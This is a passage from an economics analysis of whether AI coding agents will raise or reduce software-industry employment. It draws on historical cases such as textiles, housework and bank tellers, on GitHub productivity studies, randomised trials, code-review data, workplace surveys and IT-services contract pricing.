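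The curves account for at least 98% of the variation in consumption per person, though such a close fit is less impressive given that productivity and consumption both changed smoothly for most of the period. When Bessen fitted a simpler curve and replaced productivity with the calendar year, the predictions for textiles and steel hardly changed. He took this as reassurance that short-term swings in demand were not distorting his results. But it also means that the data can't easily separate the effect of falling prices from anything else that changed steadily over the same decades. Satisfied demand is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the well-documented rise and fall of employment.

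### Housework and rising standards

Housework is the classic case of people wanting work done better, whereas cotton customers mostly wanted more of the same thing. *More Work for Mother* (1985, first published in 1983), by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, makes this argument, which she summarised in the Invention & Technology article *Less Work For Mother?* Time studies from the first decades of the twentieth century found that American housewives did 50 to 60 hours of housework a week. Half a century later, full-time housewives with washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators still did 50 to 60 hours.

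Despite labour-saving machines, time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964, as families washed more. They started changing two sheets a week instead of one, and teenagers put on clean underwear every day instead of every weekend. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing roughly ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. Households that used to haul their rugs outside and beat them twice a year also began vacuuming every week, and some did it every day.

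Higher standards only partly explain Cowan's hours. Many households, including some very poor ones, had paid a laundress or a commercial laundry, and the electric washer brought that work home. With the car, housewives began driving to fetch groceries that shops used to deliver. Cowan's hours therefore include both work that grew because people wanted more and work that moved from paid workers to unpaid ones. The work that moved is a poor precedent for headcount at a software firm, because it more closely resembles customers using coding agents to write programs they used to buy.

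Paid household service did shrink. According to Cowan's article in Invention & Technology, the number of servants in the United States fell from about 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households grew by a fifth. The number of servants per thousand households therefore fell from 91 to 58. Machines can't have caused much of that decline, because few homes had them yet. Even in 1926, only about a quarter of families in Zanesville, Ohio, owned an electric washer.

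Later researchers disputed the claim that hours had stayed constant, which rested largely on published tables from diaries that American homemakers kept for the Department of Agriculture between 1924 and 1932. In *Housework now takes much less time* (2016), Gershuny and Harms compared the original diaries with modern ones and found that core housework had fallen substantially among rural women, while childcare and shopping had increased. Valerie Ramey estimated that, among people aged 18 to 64, women spent 18 fewer hours a week on homemaking in 2005 than in 1900, and men spent about 13 more. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, the average adult spent only two or three hours less. NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008) summarises her estimates.

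These findings conflict less than their titles do, partly because they cover different people. In Cowan's figures, employed wives did about 35 hours of housework a week, and the share of married women with jobs rose from 25% in 1950 to 50% in 1980. If full-time housewives stayed at 55 hours and employed wives at 35, the rise in employment alone would cut the average by five hours. Cowan's result holds best for full-time housewives and for total housework time. For cooking, cleaning and laundry alone, the later evidence is better and shows that machines did eventually save time.

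Comparing homes with and without machines hasn't settled the matter either. Bittman, Rice and Wajcman found that households with more equipment did, if anything, more domestic work. *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004) argues that they mistook differences between households for change over time. A family with four children is more likely to own a dryer, but would have more washing to do even without one. Firms that buy AI tools may likewise have differed from other firms before buying them.

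For staffing, the biggest difference between a home and a firm is that housework is unpaid. A housewife who began changing the sheets twice as often added nothing to anyone's wage bill, but a software firm that raises its standards has to pay for the extra work unless its salaried engineers work longer hours. Cowan's history is good evidence that expectations can absorb a very large gain in productivity, but much weaker evidence that an employer would keep paying for the labour.

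### Bank tellers and typesetters

American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and greatly increased their number from the mid-1990s. Bessen reports that the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers increased the number of urban branches by 43%. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling financial products.

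The two figures together imply about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches, although people often tell this story as one of automation creating jobs. Over a longer period, the national number of tellers rose from about 250,000 in 1970 to half a million some 45 years later, according to the economist David Autor, writing for TED. Cash machines were not the only reason for the new branches, as deregulation had also allowed banks to open more of them, according to an essay quoted by paxys, a commenter on the forum Hacker News.

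Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* reports that there were 472,000 tellers in 2018, over 10% more than in 2000. The number has fallen since, as customers have moved to banking by phone. Cash machines took over some of the work done at branches but also made branches cheaper to run. Phones remove much of the reason to visit a branch, so opening more branches no longer makes up for the tasks tellers have lost. Judging automation's effect on tellers from its first forty years would have missed this decline, because a different technology caused it.

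Typesetters lost their jobs even though related work grew. In the 1980s Bessen developed desktop publishing software that showed a page on screen as it would look in print. Demand for typesetting fell sharply and demand for graphic designers rose, according to Boston University's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020). Bessen gives a similar account of telephone switchboards, where automatic systems left fewer operators but more receptionists. Accounting software took over some of bookkeepers' work, so a company's finance department can grow without adding jobs for bookkeepers. Software firms could similarly keep their total headcount while employing fewer people whose main skill is writing code.

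The new jobs may not pay most people more. Bessen found that the median designer's wage had stagnated for 30 years while wages for the top tenth rose, because most designers still worked mainly in print and the demand was for people who could design for the web and phones.

### Where software might be on the curve

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, expects AI to add jobs in industries where the product has many uses and large needs are unmet, and to cut them where customers already have most of what they want. Software seems closer to the first kind, but cloth still had most of its growth ahead when its fitted curve turned. New products can also move the turning point. Bessen notes that people who predicted technological unemployment in the past consistently failed to anticipate major new uses and sources of demand.

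In Bessen's model, elasticity falls as the price does, so faster automation brings the turning point sooner, although he treats its speed as affecting only the pace of change. Cotton mills raised output per hour by 2.9% a year and needed about 80 years to increase it tenfold. If AI did the same for software in ten years, and prices fell to match, the industry would move as far along its curve in that decade as cotton did in those 80 years, leaving workers and schools less time to adjust.

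The historical pattern also depends on machines doing only part of the work. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. Telegraph operators also disappeared, but because people stopped sending telegrams. In 2019, he expected AI to follow this pattern for another ten or twenty years because it still failed badly at many things people could do.

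Coding agents cast doubt on that expectation sooner than he thought likely. The power loom made cloth cheap enough for curtains, but people still had to cut and sew them. Desktop publishing software could set type, but a person still had to do the design. But when cheaper code leads a company to start a new project, coding agents can write much of the new program and its tests.

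## Developer activity data and experiments: how much extra code becomes finished software

GitHub, the dominant website for storing and sharing code, keeps a dated record of every commit, pull request and release, so researchers can use it to check whether people who use coding agents finish more programs. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who uses which coding tool, and followed more than 100,000 developers. They estimate that a developer who takes up every generation of AI tool makes about 180% more commits but only about 30% more releases.

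### How they compared developers

The study covers three generations of tools. The first is autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022 as Copilot. The other two are coding agents. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code running on the developer's own computer, work while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex running remotely, work alone and finish by opening a pull request.

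Demirer and colleagues used traces that the tools leave behind to determine when each developer adopted them. For example, Claude Code reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so they counted a developer's first change to such a file as the start of adoption. For Copilot's autocomplete, they used Microsoft's subscription records.

Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been active on the same date (or in the same week) one year earlier, had made a similar number of commits in the preceding eleven weeks, and had never visibly adopted any of the tools. For example, someone who started using Claude Code on 10 June 2025 was matched with someone who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same week would have been misleading, because people tend to pick up a new tool at the start of a busy period, when their output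 would have risen anyway, and because by 2025 many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI in private.

They then divided each developer's weekly output by their own average before adoption, and measured how far the two groups had diverged 21 to 30 weeks later. This weights every developer equally, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain, as does going from 50 to 100. The results therefore describe the average user in a sample that includes many occasional contributors as well as full-time professionals.

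### From lines of code to releases

| Change after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The headline figures are sums across the columns. Commits rise by roughly 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% with all three. Added up the same way, projects rise by 50% and releases by 30%. The middle column gives a separate comparison for interactive agents alone, with 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

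The cumulative comparison slightly overstates the drop from 180% to 30%. Autonomous agents could not publish a release themselves, so they count only toward the 180%. Without them, the drop is from about 140% to 30%, which is still large.

Lines of code are the weakest measure here because agents tend to write longer code than people do. But the gain also shrinks between commits and releases, where code length matters much less. The one clear exception is that autonomous agents raised pull requests by more than commits. These agents open pull requests themselves, so they add output at that stage beyond what comes from the extra commits.

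### Why the release figure is shaky

The 20% figure for releases is the most relevant to finished software, but it is also one of the least certain. Demirer and colleagues could calculate it only for developers whose projects had a release in the weeks before adoption, about 14,000 of the 121,000 adoptions of agents. This excludes developers who released something for the first time with an agent's help, so the figure could be too low.

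Other features of the data could make the estimated effect on releases too high. The measure is the number of a developer's recent projects that put out a release in a given week, so it can rise when developers contribute to more projects, even if no project releases more often. Demirer and colleagues also applied their method to Docker, a software-packaging tool unrelated to AI, and found 12% more releases after developers adopted it. Docker may itself help developers release software. But if the 12% only reflects developers adopting tools at busy times, the effect of interactive agents on releases is nearer 8% than 20%.

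The effects also varied widely by tool and by developer. Claude Code users had 29% more releases, while the estimates are about 1% for Copilot's interactive agent and zero for interactive use of Codex. Among the tenth of developers whose projects already released most often, releases did not rise. With interactive agents, the most active quarter of developers made 62% more commits, compared with 217% more for the least active quarter. Engineers at software firms probably have more in common with the most active developers than with someone who commits code every other week, so 2025's agents may have had almost no effect on their releases.

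The tools have improved since. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. The developer data end in March 2026, so they don't show how later models affected releases.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which software passes through a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing or deciding what belongs in a release. How much of a gain gets through depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If it were very high, a firm could make up for too few reviewers by producing more code, while if it were zero, extra code would add nothing without more reviewers, just as extra lorries deliver nothing without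 more drivers. The estimate is 0.25, which is much closer to zero substitution than to easy substitution.

Suppose one stage produces *A* times as much as before, and human effort at the next stage stays the same. With their estimates, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × *A*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Doubling the supply of code raises output at the next stage by 43%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 59%. Five such steps separate lines of code from releases, so if AI did nothing except write code, even an unlimited supply would raise releases by about 9%.

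Agents have already raised releases by 20%, which is above that limit. They also raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents help directly with later stages, and they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of those stages.

They call the exercise suggestive, and it is little more than that, because they fitted two numbers to the results for autocomplete and assumed that both are the same at every stage. The model also holds human effort fixed, whereas a real firm with more code than it can review can move programmers into reviewing or hire reviewers. In an interview with Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommended smaller teams and more resources for the later stages.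 He said firms could do that by retraining staff or hiring, or could keep all their developers and run more teams. A strong bottleneck shows where an extra person would be most useful, but the firm may still not want more people in total.

### Randomised trials and METR's difficulties

Even with careful matching, adopters may have differed from their counterparts in unrecorded ways. Randomised experiments avoid that problem, but the best-known ones tested older tools. Cui and co-authors ran three field experiments with software developers and found that autocomplete raised productivity by about 26%, according to Demirer and colleagues. That is lower than the 36% in the GitHub data, but close to the 21% to 26% there for everyone except the least active quarter. The agreement is reassuring, though Demirer and Musolff worked on both studies.

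METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in early 2025. It asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list a total of 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them faster.

METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

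METR does not trust these numbers, because the design had become hard to run. More developers refused to take part, since it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another never completed any of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Developers who ran agents in the background while working on something else also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

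The tasks where AI helps most never entered METR's experiment, which tends to make AI look less useful than it was. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, reports METR's overall estimate as a 6% speed-up. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers raises the re-analysis's estimate to 20%, under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large speed-ups.

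The refusals also suggest that expectations had changed. Within about a year, some experienced programmers had come to think that working without AI wasn't worth $50 an hour. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, so the lower pay may explain part of their reluctance.

### Are newer agents easing the review bottleneck?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21.

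The announcement itself changed little. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with further use. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised pull requests per developer by about 46%. The true figure could be anything up to a doubling, depending on how much of a company-wide surge in early 2026 was also due to AI. Pull requests got larger over the period, so developers weren't reaching the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022, but only 12%, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, in older ones. That fits METR's early finding that AI slowed down developers working on mature code.

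Demirer and colleagues attribute the effect's growth to better models, but He and colleagues found no additional gain for AI users after any model release. However, hardly anyone at the company was working without AI by then, so there were few non-users to compare them with.

Review did become a bottleneck. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company's staff did more reviewing in total, but it closed most of the gap with automated review, so people looked at a smaller share of the changes:

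| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human review didn't get faster. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though it would miss faults that take a long time to appear.

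This counts against the idea that bottlenecks protect jobs. Management expected more output and engineers delivered it, but software did most of the extra reviewing. The number of people submitting code seems to have grown by about half, since total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 and the average per developer by only 2.1. Some of the additional people may have been managers who had gone back to coding, so the increase isn't a count of new hires. The company also gave its engineers unlimited AI budgets, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound rather than typical.

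AI review doesn't seem to have solved the problem elsewhere. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Developers who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, though overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to use AI, which would hide some of its benefit. Among the developers asked how reviewing had changed, 71% said they now concentrated more on design and intent, and 56% spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this shift towards deciding, but it doesn't show how many reviewers a firm needs.

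In public projects, people now review agents' work more often. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for people's pull requests. Agents' pull requests were still merged faster than human ones in every month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests were merged faster, even though those from four of the five agents it covered drew more comments than people's did. This may be partly because developers give some agents simpler work.

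The extra checking for each change looks modest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Agents' code is also not always worse. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that developers reversed Codex's changes about half as often as human ones, in data that end in July 2025. A reviewer's main problem is therefore probably the number of changes, which better code from newer agents would not reduce. Reviewers would have less to do if firms had people review fewer changes, or if people trusted AI reviewers enough not to check their work. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) reports that developers still need to verify and deal with many comments from AI reviewers.

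### More apps, but no more users

GitHub releases measure only what developers publish. To see whether anyone used the extra software, Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

Apple's store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play fell for a long time, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, though that growth began before agents were common. SourceForge showed no acceleration.

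Usage of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings (on Apple's store) or installations (on Google's and Chrome's) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for Apple and Google were roughly flat between 2024 and 2025, while Chrome's continued to fall. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

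They offer two explanations but cannot tell which is right. The additional apps may be weak, because AI makes an app easy to publish but not to test, polish and adapt to what people want. Or the apps may be as good as before, but people haven't found them because search rankings and users' attention don't expand with the number of apps. The difference matters for staffing because more human work might be worthwhile if the apps are weak, whereas extra engineers would mostly be competing for the same users (business stealing) if attention is the limit.

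Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the new apps don't match people's tastes any better, because a growing share fails to find even a small audience. That doesn't quite follow, since the number of apps that find an audience can rise while the share falls. If a store went from 40,000 new apps a month to 80,000, and the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Usage may also be slow to respond, since agents had been widely available for barely a year.

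The marketplaces are a poor test of the price elasticity of demand, because many apps were already free and cheaper code can't lower their price. They also leave out much of the software that engineers are paid to write. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't cover enterprise software or the internal software companies build for themselves. Levie expects the unmet demand to be in those markets. A count of new apps also misses improvements to existing products, although customers with rising expectations may well want a better version of a program they already have.

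Activity data are much better evidence about supply than about demand. They can show how much more code developers produce and how much of it reaches a release, but a commit looks the same whether a customer asked for the change, a manager set a higher target, or an agent made it easy to try. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each developer's output of new features roughly doubled and bug fixes rose 2.6 times, but the pull requests can't show whether customers wanted any of these changes or paid more because of them.

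## Surveys and usage data: whether customers and managers expect more

Surveys and contracts can sometimes show who wanted the extra code. The distinction between managers and customers matters because a manager can double a team's targets without any customer paying more, while customers who pay for a better product help pay the people who make it.

### What managers expect

Only 25% of employees report higher output expectations, even though AI tools are available to them, according to *The Hidden Workforce Costs of AI*, an article for the research firm Gartner (Bansch and Coyle, 2026). But 54% of managers say AI has increased workplace expectations, according to *How AI turned your best work into the bare minimum*, a Fortune commentary from August (Schawbel, 2026).

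Schawbel gave no source for the 54%, and it comes right after some Gallup figures, so readers could easily take it for Gallup's. It almost certainly comes from *AI's Impact on the Workplace in 2026* (2026), which has the same figure in nearly the same words. Beautiful.ai, which sells AI presentation software, surveyed 3,000 American managers online for it between 14 and 16 February 2026. Of these managers, 54% believed that AI had increased workplace expectations, and 36% said expectations had stayed the same. "Workplace expectations" could refer to output or to learning to use AI. It is also unclear whether the managers were describing what they expect of their staff or what their own bosses expect of them.

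Bansch and Coyle give no sample size, date or question wording for the 25% figure, and Gartner doesn't seem to have published the underlying survey. Gartner's *HR Leaders Must Evolve Pay for Performance in the Age of AI* (2026) draws on a December 2025 survey of 1,622 people about a closely related subject, but doesn't include the figure. Bansch and Coyle use the 25% figure to warn that companies will overpay on bonuses if staff produce more with AI while their targets stay the same.

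The two figures differ partly because one describes employees and the other managers, and because "output" is narrower than "workplace expectations". Gartner's figure may also include many employees who have AI tools but hardly use them. WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026) comes closest to testing the claim about output. It covers 2,037 American workers who use AI in their jobs, surveyed from 10 to 20 June 2026, and 51% of them said that, because of AI, their manager or team now wanted more work done in the same time. If only half of Gartner's employees used AI, and nobody else noticed a change, the same 51% would be about 25% of all employees. The share of AI users in Gartner's sample is a guess, but the example shows that the figures need not conflict.

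In two other surveys, the consulting firm BCG (2026) asked whether the bar for "good enough" work had risen, and the careers site Resume Templates asked whether people had more to do.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bansch and Coyle | Employees, number and date not given | 25% report higher output expectations |
| *AI’s Impact on the Workplace in 2026* | 3,000 US managers, February 2026 | 54% say AI has increased workplace expectations |
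| WalkMe | 2,037 US workers who use AI, June 2026 | 51% say their manager or team expects more output in the same time |
| BCG | Nearly 12,000 staff, managers and leaders in over a dozen markets, 2026 | 60% say the bar for "good enough" work is higher |
| Resume Templates | Workers, early 2026 | 31% say their workload has increased since AI arrived |

Only 16% of workers in the Resume Templates survey said their workload had decreased, according to Allwork.Space (2026), so about half noticed no change. Higher expectations don't always mean a heavier workload, because AI may do the extra work.

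Most of these organisations sell AI products or advice about using them, so their results call for some caution. A bigger problem is that people tend to say more is expected of them whatever the cause. Gartner (2026) surveyed 2,947 employees and managers in November and December 2025, and 47% of the managers said that more was expected of them than a year earlier and that they had to work harder. That finding wasn't about AI, but the figure is not far below Beautiful.ai's 54%. In 2024, before coding agents were common, about 81% of executives in a survey by the freelance marketplace Upwork said they had increased their demands on workers, according to Fortune (2024).

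None of these surveys measures how much expectations have risen, which matters most for headcount. In the quality model described earlier, a 50% gain in productivity leaves headcount unchanged only if standards also rise by 50%. An engineer would answer yes to WalkMe's question whether their manager wanted 5% more work or twice as much. Some workers told Resume Templates that their employers now expect two or even four times as much work, but these workers are probably unusual.

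Many companies haven't decided what they want in return for the time AI saves. Gartner (2025) surveyed 114 HR leaders in July 2025 and found that only 7% of companies give employees guidelines on how to use that time. In BCG's survey, 42% of the frontline employees who regularly use AI said they saved eight hours a week (53% in IT departments). But 66% received little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and more than half said they weren't putting it into more strategic work. Many managers who use AI heavily therefore probably do expect more, but it is less likely that they have raised their expectations by the full amount of the gain.

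### Whether people work more

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, give the most detailed account of how expectations rise, in early results published in Harvard Business Review in February 2026. Ye spent eight months observing a 200-person American technology company and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company offered all its staff AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them, according to ITPro. People still worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day.

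In an interview with Counts, of the university's business school, Ye said people took on tasks that used to belong to a colleague, or that nobody would have attempted. Ye said they sent prompts over lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and left agents running while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

This could happen without anyone raising a target. Ye's explanation is that people take on more because it is exciting at first, and the extra effort gradually becomes the standard. If so, higher output can come before higher expectations, and managers may only be getting used to what their staff already do. But this is a single company with no comparison, and Ye said only that standards can change this way and gave no measurements.

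Such a company also may not need more people. An employee who works evenings for the same salary does work that might otherwise have justified a new hire. When designers or product managers write their own code, engineers may have less to do, although Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* notes that engineers can end up helping colleagues whose AI-written programs are incomplete.

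The same article reports data from Multitudes, a New Zealand company that helps businesses track their software teams, on more than 500 developers during several AI rollouts. Developers merged 27.2% more pull requests, and their commits outside normal working hours rose by 19.6%. Lauren Peate, who runs Multitudes, said that people felt under pressure to get more done and that this seemed to contribute to the longer hours, though the data don't prove that AI caused either change.

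Commits outside working hours can rise without anyone working longer, if people commit more code at all times of day. If total commits rose by 27.2%, as merged pull requests did, the share made outside working hours fell by about 6%. Commits and pull requests don't always grow at the same rate, so the share may instead have risen. Peate's interviews are better evidence of pressure than the commit count.

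Some of the extra work may come from repairs and failed attempts to use AI rather than from higher expectations. Google's DORA research team surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that heavier AI use was associated with more changes that teams had to reverse or patch after release. In WalkMe's survey, 50.2% of workers said they had at some point spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand.

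Broader studies don't find that AI users work longer. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), users in professional jobs reported working about 2.8% fewer hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, and those in administrative jobs about 1.9% fewer. The reductions were larger in occupations more exposed to AI, including programming. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on hours or earnings. That study came before coding agents spread. Unchanged hours are also hard to interpret, because they could mean either that managers filled all the time AI saved or that AI saved hardly any.

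### What clients ask for when they know about AI

Most people who buy software don't know how much of it AI wrote, but the big clients of IT services firms have a good idea and negotiate over it. Firms such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, Cognizant and Accenture build and run software for other companies, often under large multi-year contracts. At renewal, the client can ask for more work at the old price or the same work at a lower price.

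Clients seem mostly to ask for lower prices. In September 2025 Jatin Dalal, Cognizant's chief financial officer, told analysts at the bank Nomura that clients had historically renegotiated 15% to 20% of contracts each year and received savings of 15% to 20%. Dalal expected AI to lead clients to renegotiate nearly 25% of contracts and seek savings of 20% to 25%, according to an article on Magzter. If the renegotiated contracts are of average size, the discounts would reduce yearly revenue from existing work by 5% to 6%, up from 2% to 4%.

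Clients also now reopen contracts within 24 months of signing, instead of waiting for renewal, to get the savings from AI sooner, according to HFS Research's *AI drives IT contract renegotiations within 24 months as pricing models shift* (2026). Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, attributes this to AI reducing the time and people the work requires. Nearshore Americas mentions an unconfirmed case in which a supplier had to cut a contract's value by 30% after the client threatened to move to a competitor offering AI-assisted work.

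A Reuters headline from August 2026 describes clients who "demand more for less". Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* reports that TCS, Infosys, Cognizant and others are increasingly tying their fees to results instead of hours, as clients ask for steep price cuts and more productivity. In these contracts, "more productivity" can simply mean a discount rather than an expectation of higher output. Nomura's account of the conversation with Dalal lists "discounts/productivity benefits" as one item. Executives also told Reuters that they were losing some work entirely because clients were using AI to do it in-house.

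Accenture is moving towards fixed prices, which let a supplier keep what it saves until the client renegotiates the contract. But TBR's *How Will Advanced AI Impact Pricing, Labor Practices and Client Expectations?* reports that cost-conscious clients are beginning to demand lower prices because of AI. Infosys forecast revenue growth of only 1.5% to 3.5% for the year to March 2027. According to Deccan Herald, the broker Motilal Oswal took this as a sign that AI was shrinking Infosys's existing business, though it also blamed competition and weak demand.

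A client who demands a discount isn't raising output expectations. The discount could still create work if clients spend the savings on more software, but the cause would then be the price elasticity of demand. The theory section showed how high that elasticity has to be.

Some evidence suggests that clients are buying more work. The Week (2026) reports that each unit of work costs less while volume and complexity rise, and that work is shifting from routine coding to integrating systems. An April 2026 brokerage report, covered in *Indian IT Services Growth Stays Range-Bound at 3% Amid AI Deflation Pressures*, assumed that prices would fall by about 3.5%. If revenue grows by 3% over the same period, clients must be buying nearly 7% more work. Some of that growth would have happened without AI, and firms would still need fewer people if output per employee grew by more than 7%.

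Analysts don't expect the extra work to make up for the lower prices soon. Nomura expects AI-driven price declines to cut Indian IT firms' revenue by 3% to 4% in the year to March 2027, though it thinks the pressure could start to ease within two or three quarters, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). The broker CLSA thinks AI-related work could outweigh the lost revenue by the year to March 2030, according to webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026). If that is right, the elasticity of demand is effectively below 1 for now and might rise above 1 later. But some of the new work will be installing AI systems, which clients want because AI exists, not because software has become cheaper.

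Small projects are a more direct test of Levie's prediction that cheaper software will create demand for work that never used to pay. If he is right, the number of small projects should be growing. Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026) reports that weak discretionary spending and AI-related pressure on prices are squeezing them instead. Clients may be cutting their budgets for unrelated reasons, or building the small projects themselves with coding agents, but in either case the firms that used to do this work aren't getting more of it.

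Beyond these contracts, there is very little direct evidence on customers. No good survey seems to exist of whether software buyers, knowing that AI made a product cheaper to build, now want more features, faster delivery, better quality or a lower price. The evidence from IT services comes from suppliers and stock analysts, not clients. It also covers buyers who can negotiate hard, unlike a small business with a monthly subscription, which can't reopen its contract and may express higher expectations only by switching to a competitor with a better product. The claim that customers expect more is therefore largely untested, and in the best available evidence they mostly ask to pay less.

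### Work that nobody would have done before

The extra work at Anthropic is easier to see, though its staff chose much of it themselves. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of Claude Code use. On average, staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so the extra work was about 16% of everything they did.

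The new work included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. About 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly organised code that people would normally have left alone. Staff said they spent slightly less time on most kinds of task but produced considerably more. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, so in 2025, at least, the extra output still took human labour.

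The 27% figure is imprecise. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked what share of people's work with Claude was work that "no one would have done" without it, and offered five ranges from "0-20%" to "80-100%", with no separate option for "none". If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these ranges, the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 37%. The first question asked for the respondent's name, which may have discouraged unflattering answers about the company's main product. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiastic users may also have been more likely to take part.

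Even if the estimate is right, it describes the supply of work more than the demand for it. An engineer might build a dashboard because it now takes only an hour, even if nobody expected it and no customer will pay for it. Some of the fixes probably improved the product or made the next task faster. But a firm that needed to save money could most easily drop the work it had never thought worth an engineer's time.

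Books show what can happen when production gets cheaper but nobody has asked for more. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that monthly releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports an increase from roughly 100,000 new e-books a month on Amazon to over 300,000. Reimers and Waldfogel took a representative sample of more than 333,000 e-books and measured how much each was read by its number of ratings, adjusted for how long it had been on sale.

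Readers could have had at least as many good books to choose from even though the average new book attracted fewer readers, as the January version of the paper explains. If the number of new books doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and their average quality stays the same, the 200th-best book will be as good as the 100th-best used to be. If average quality also falls, the 200th-best book could be better or worse than before. In the Amazon data, the 200th-best new book in a typical category and month got better, but the top 100 did not.

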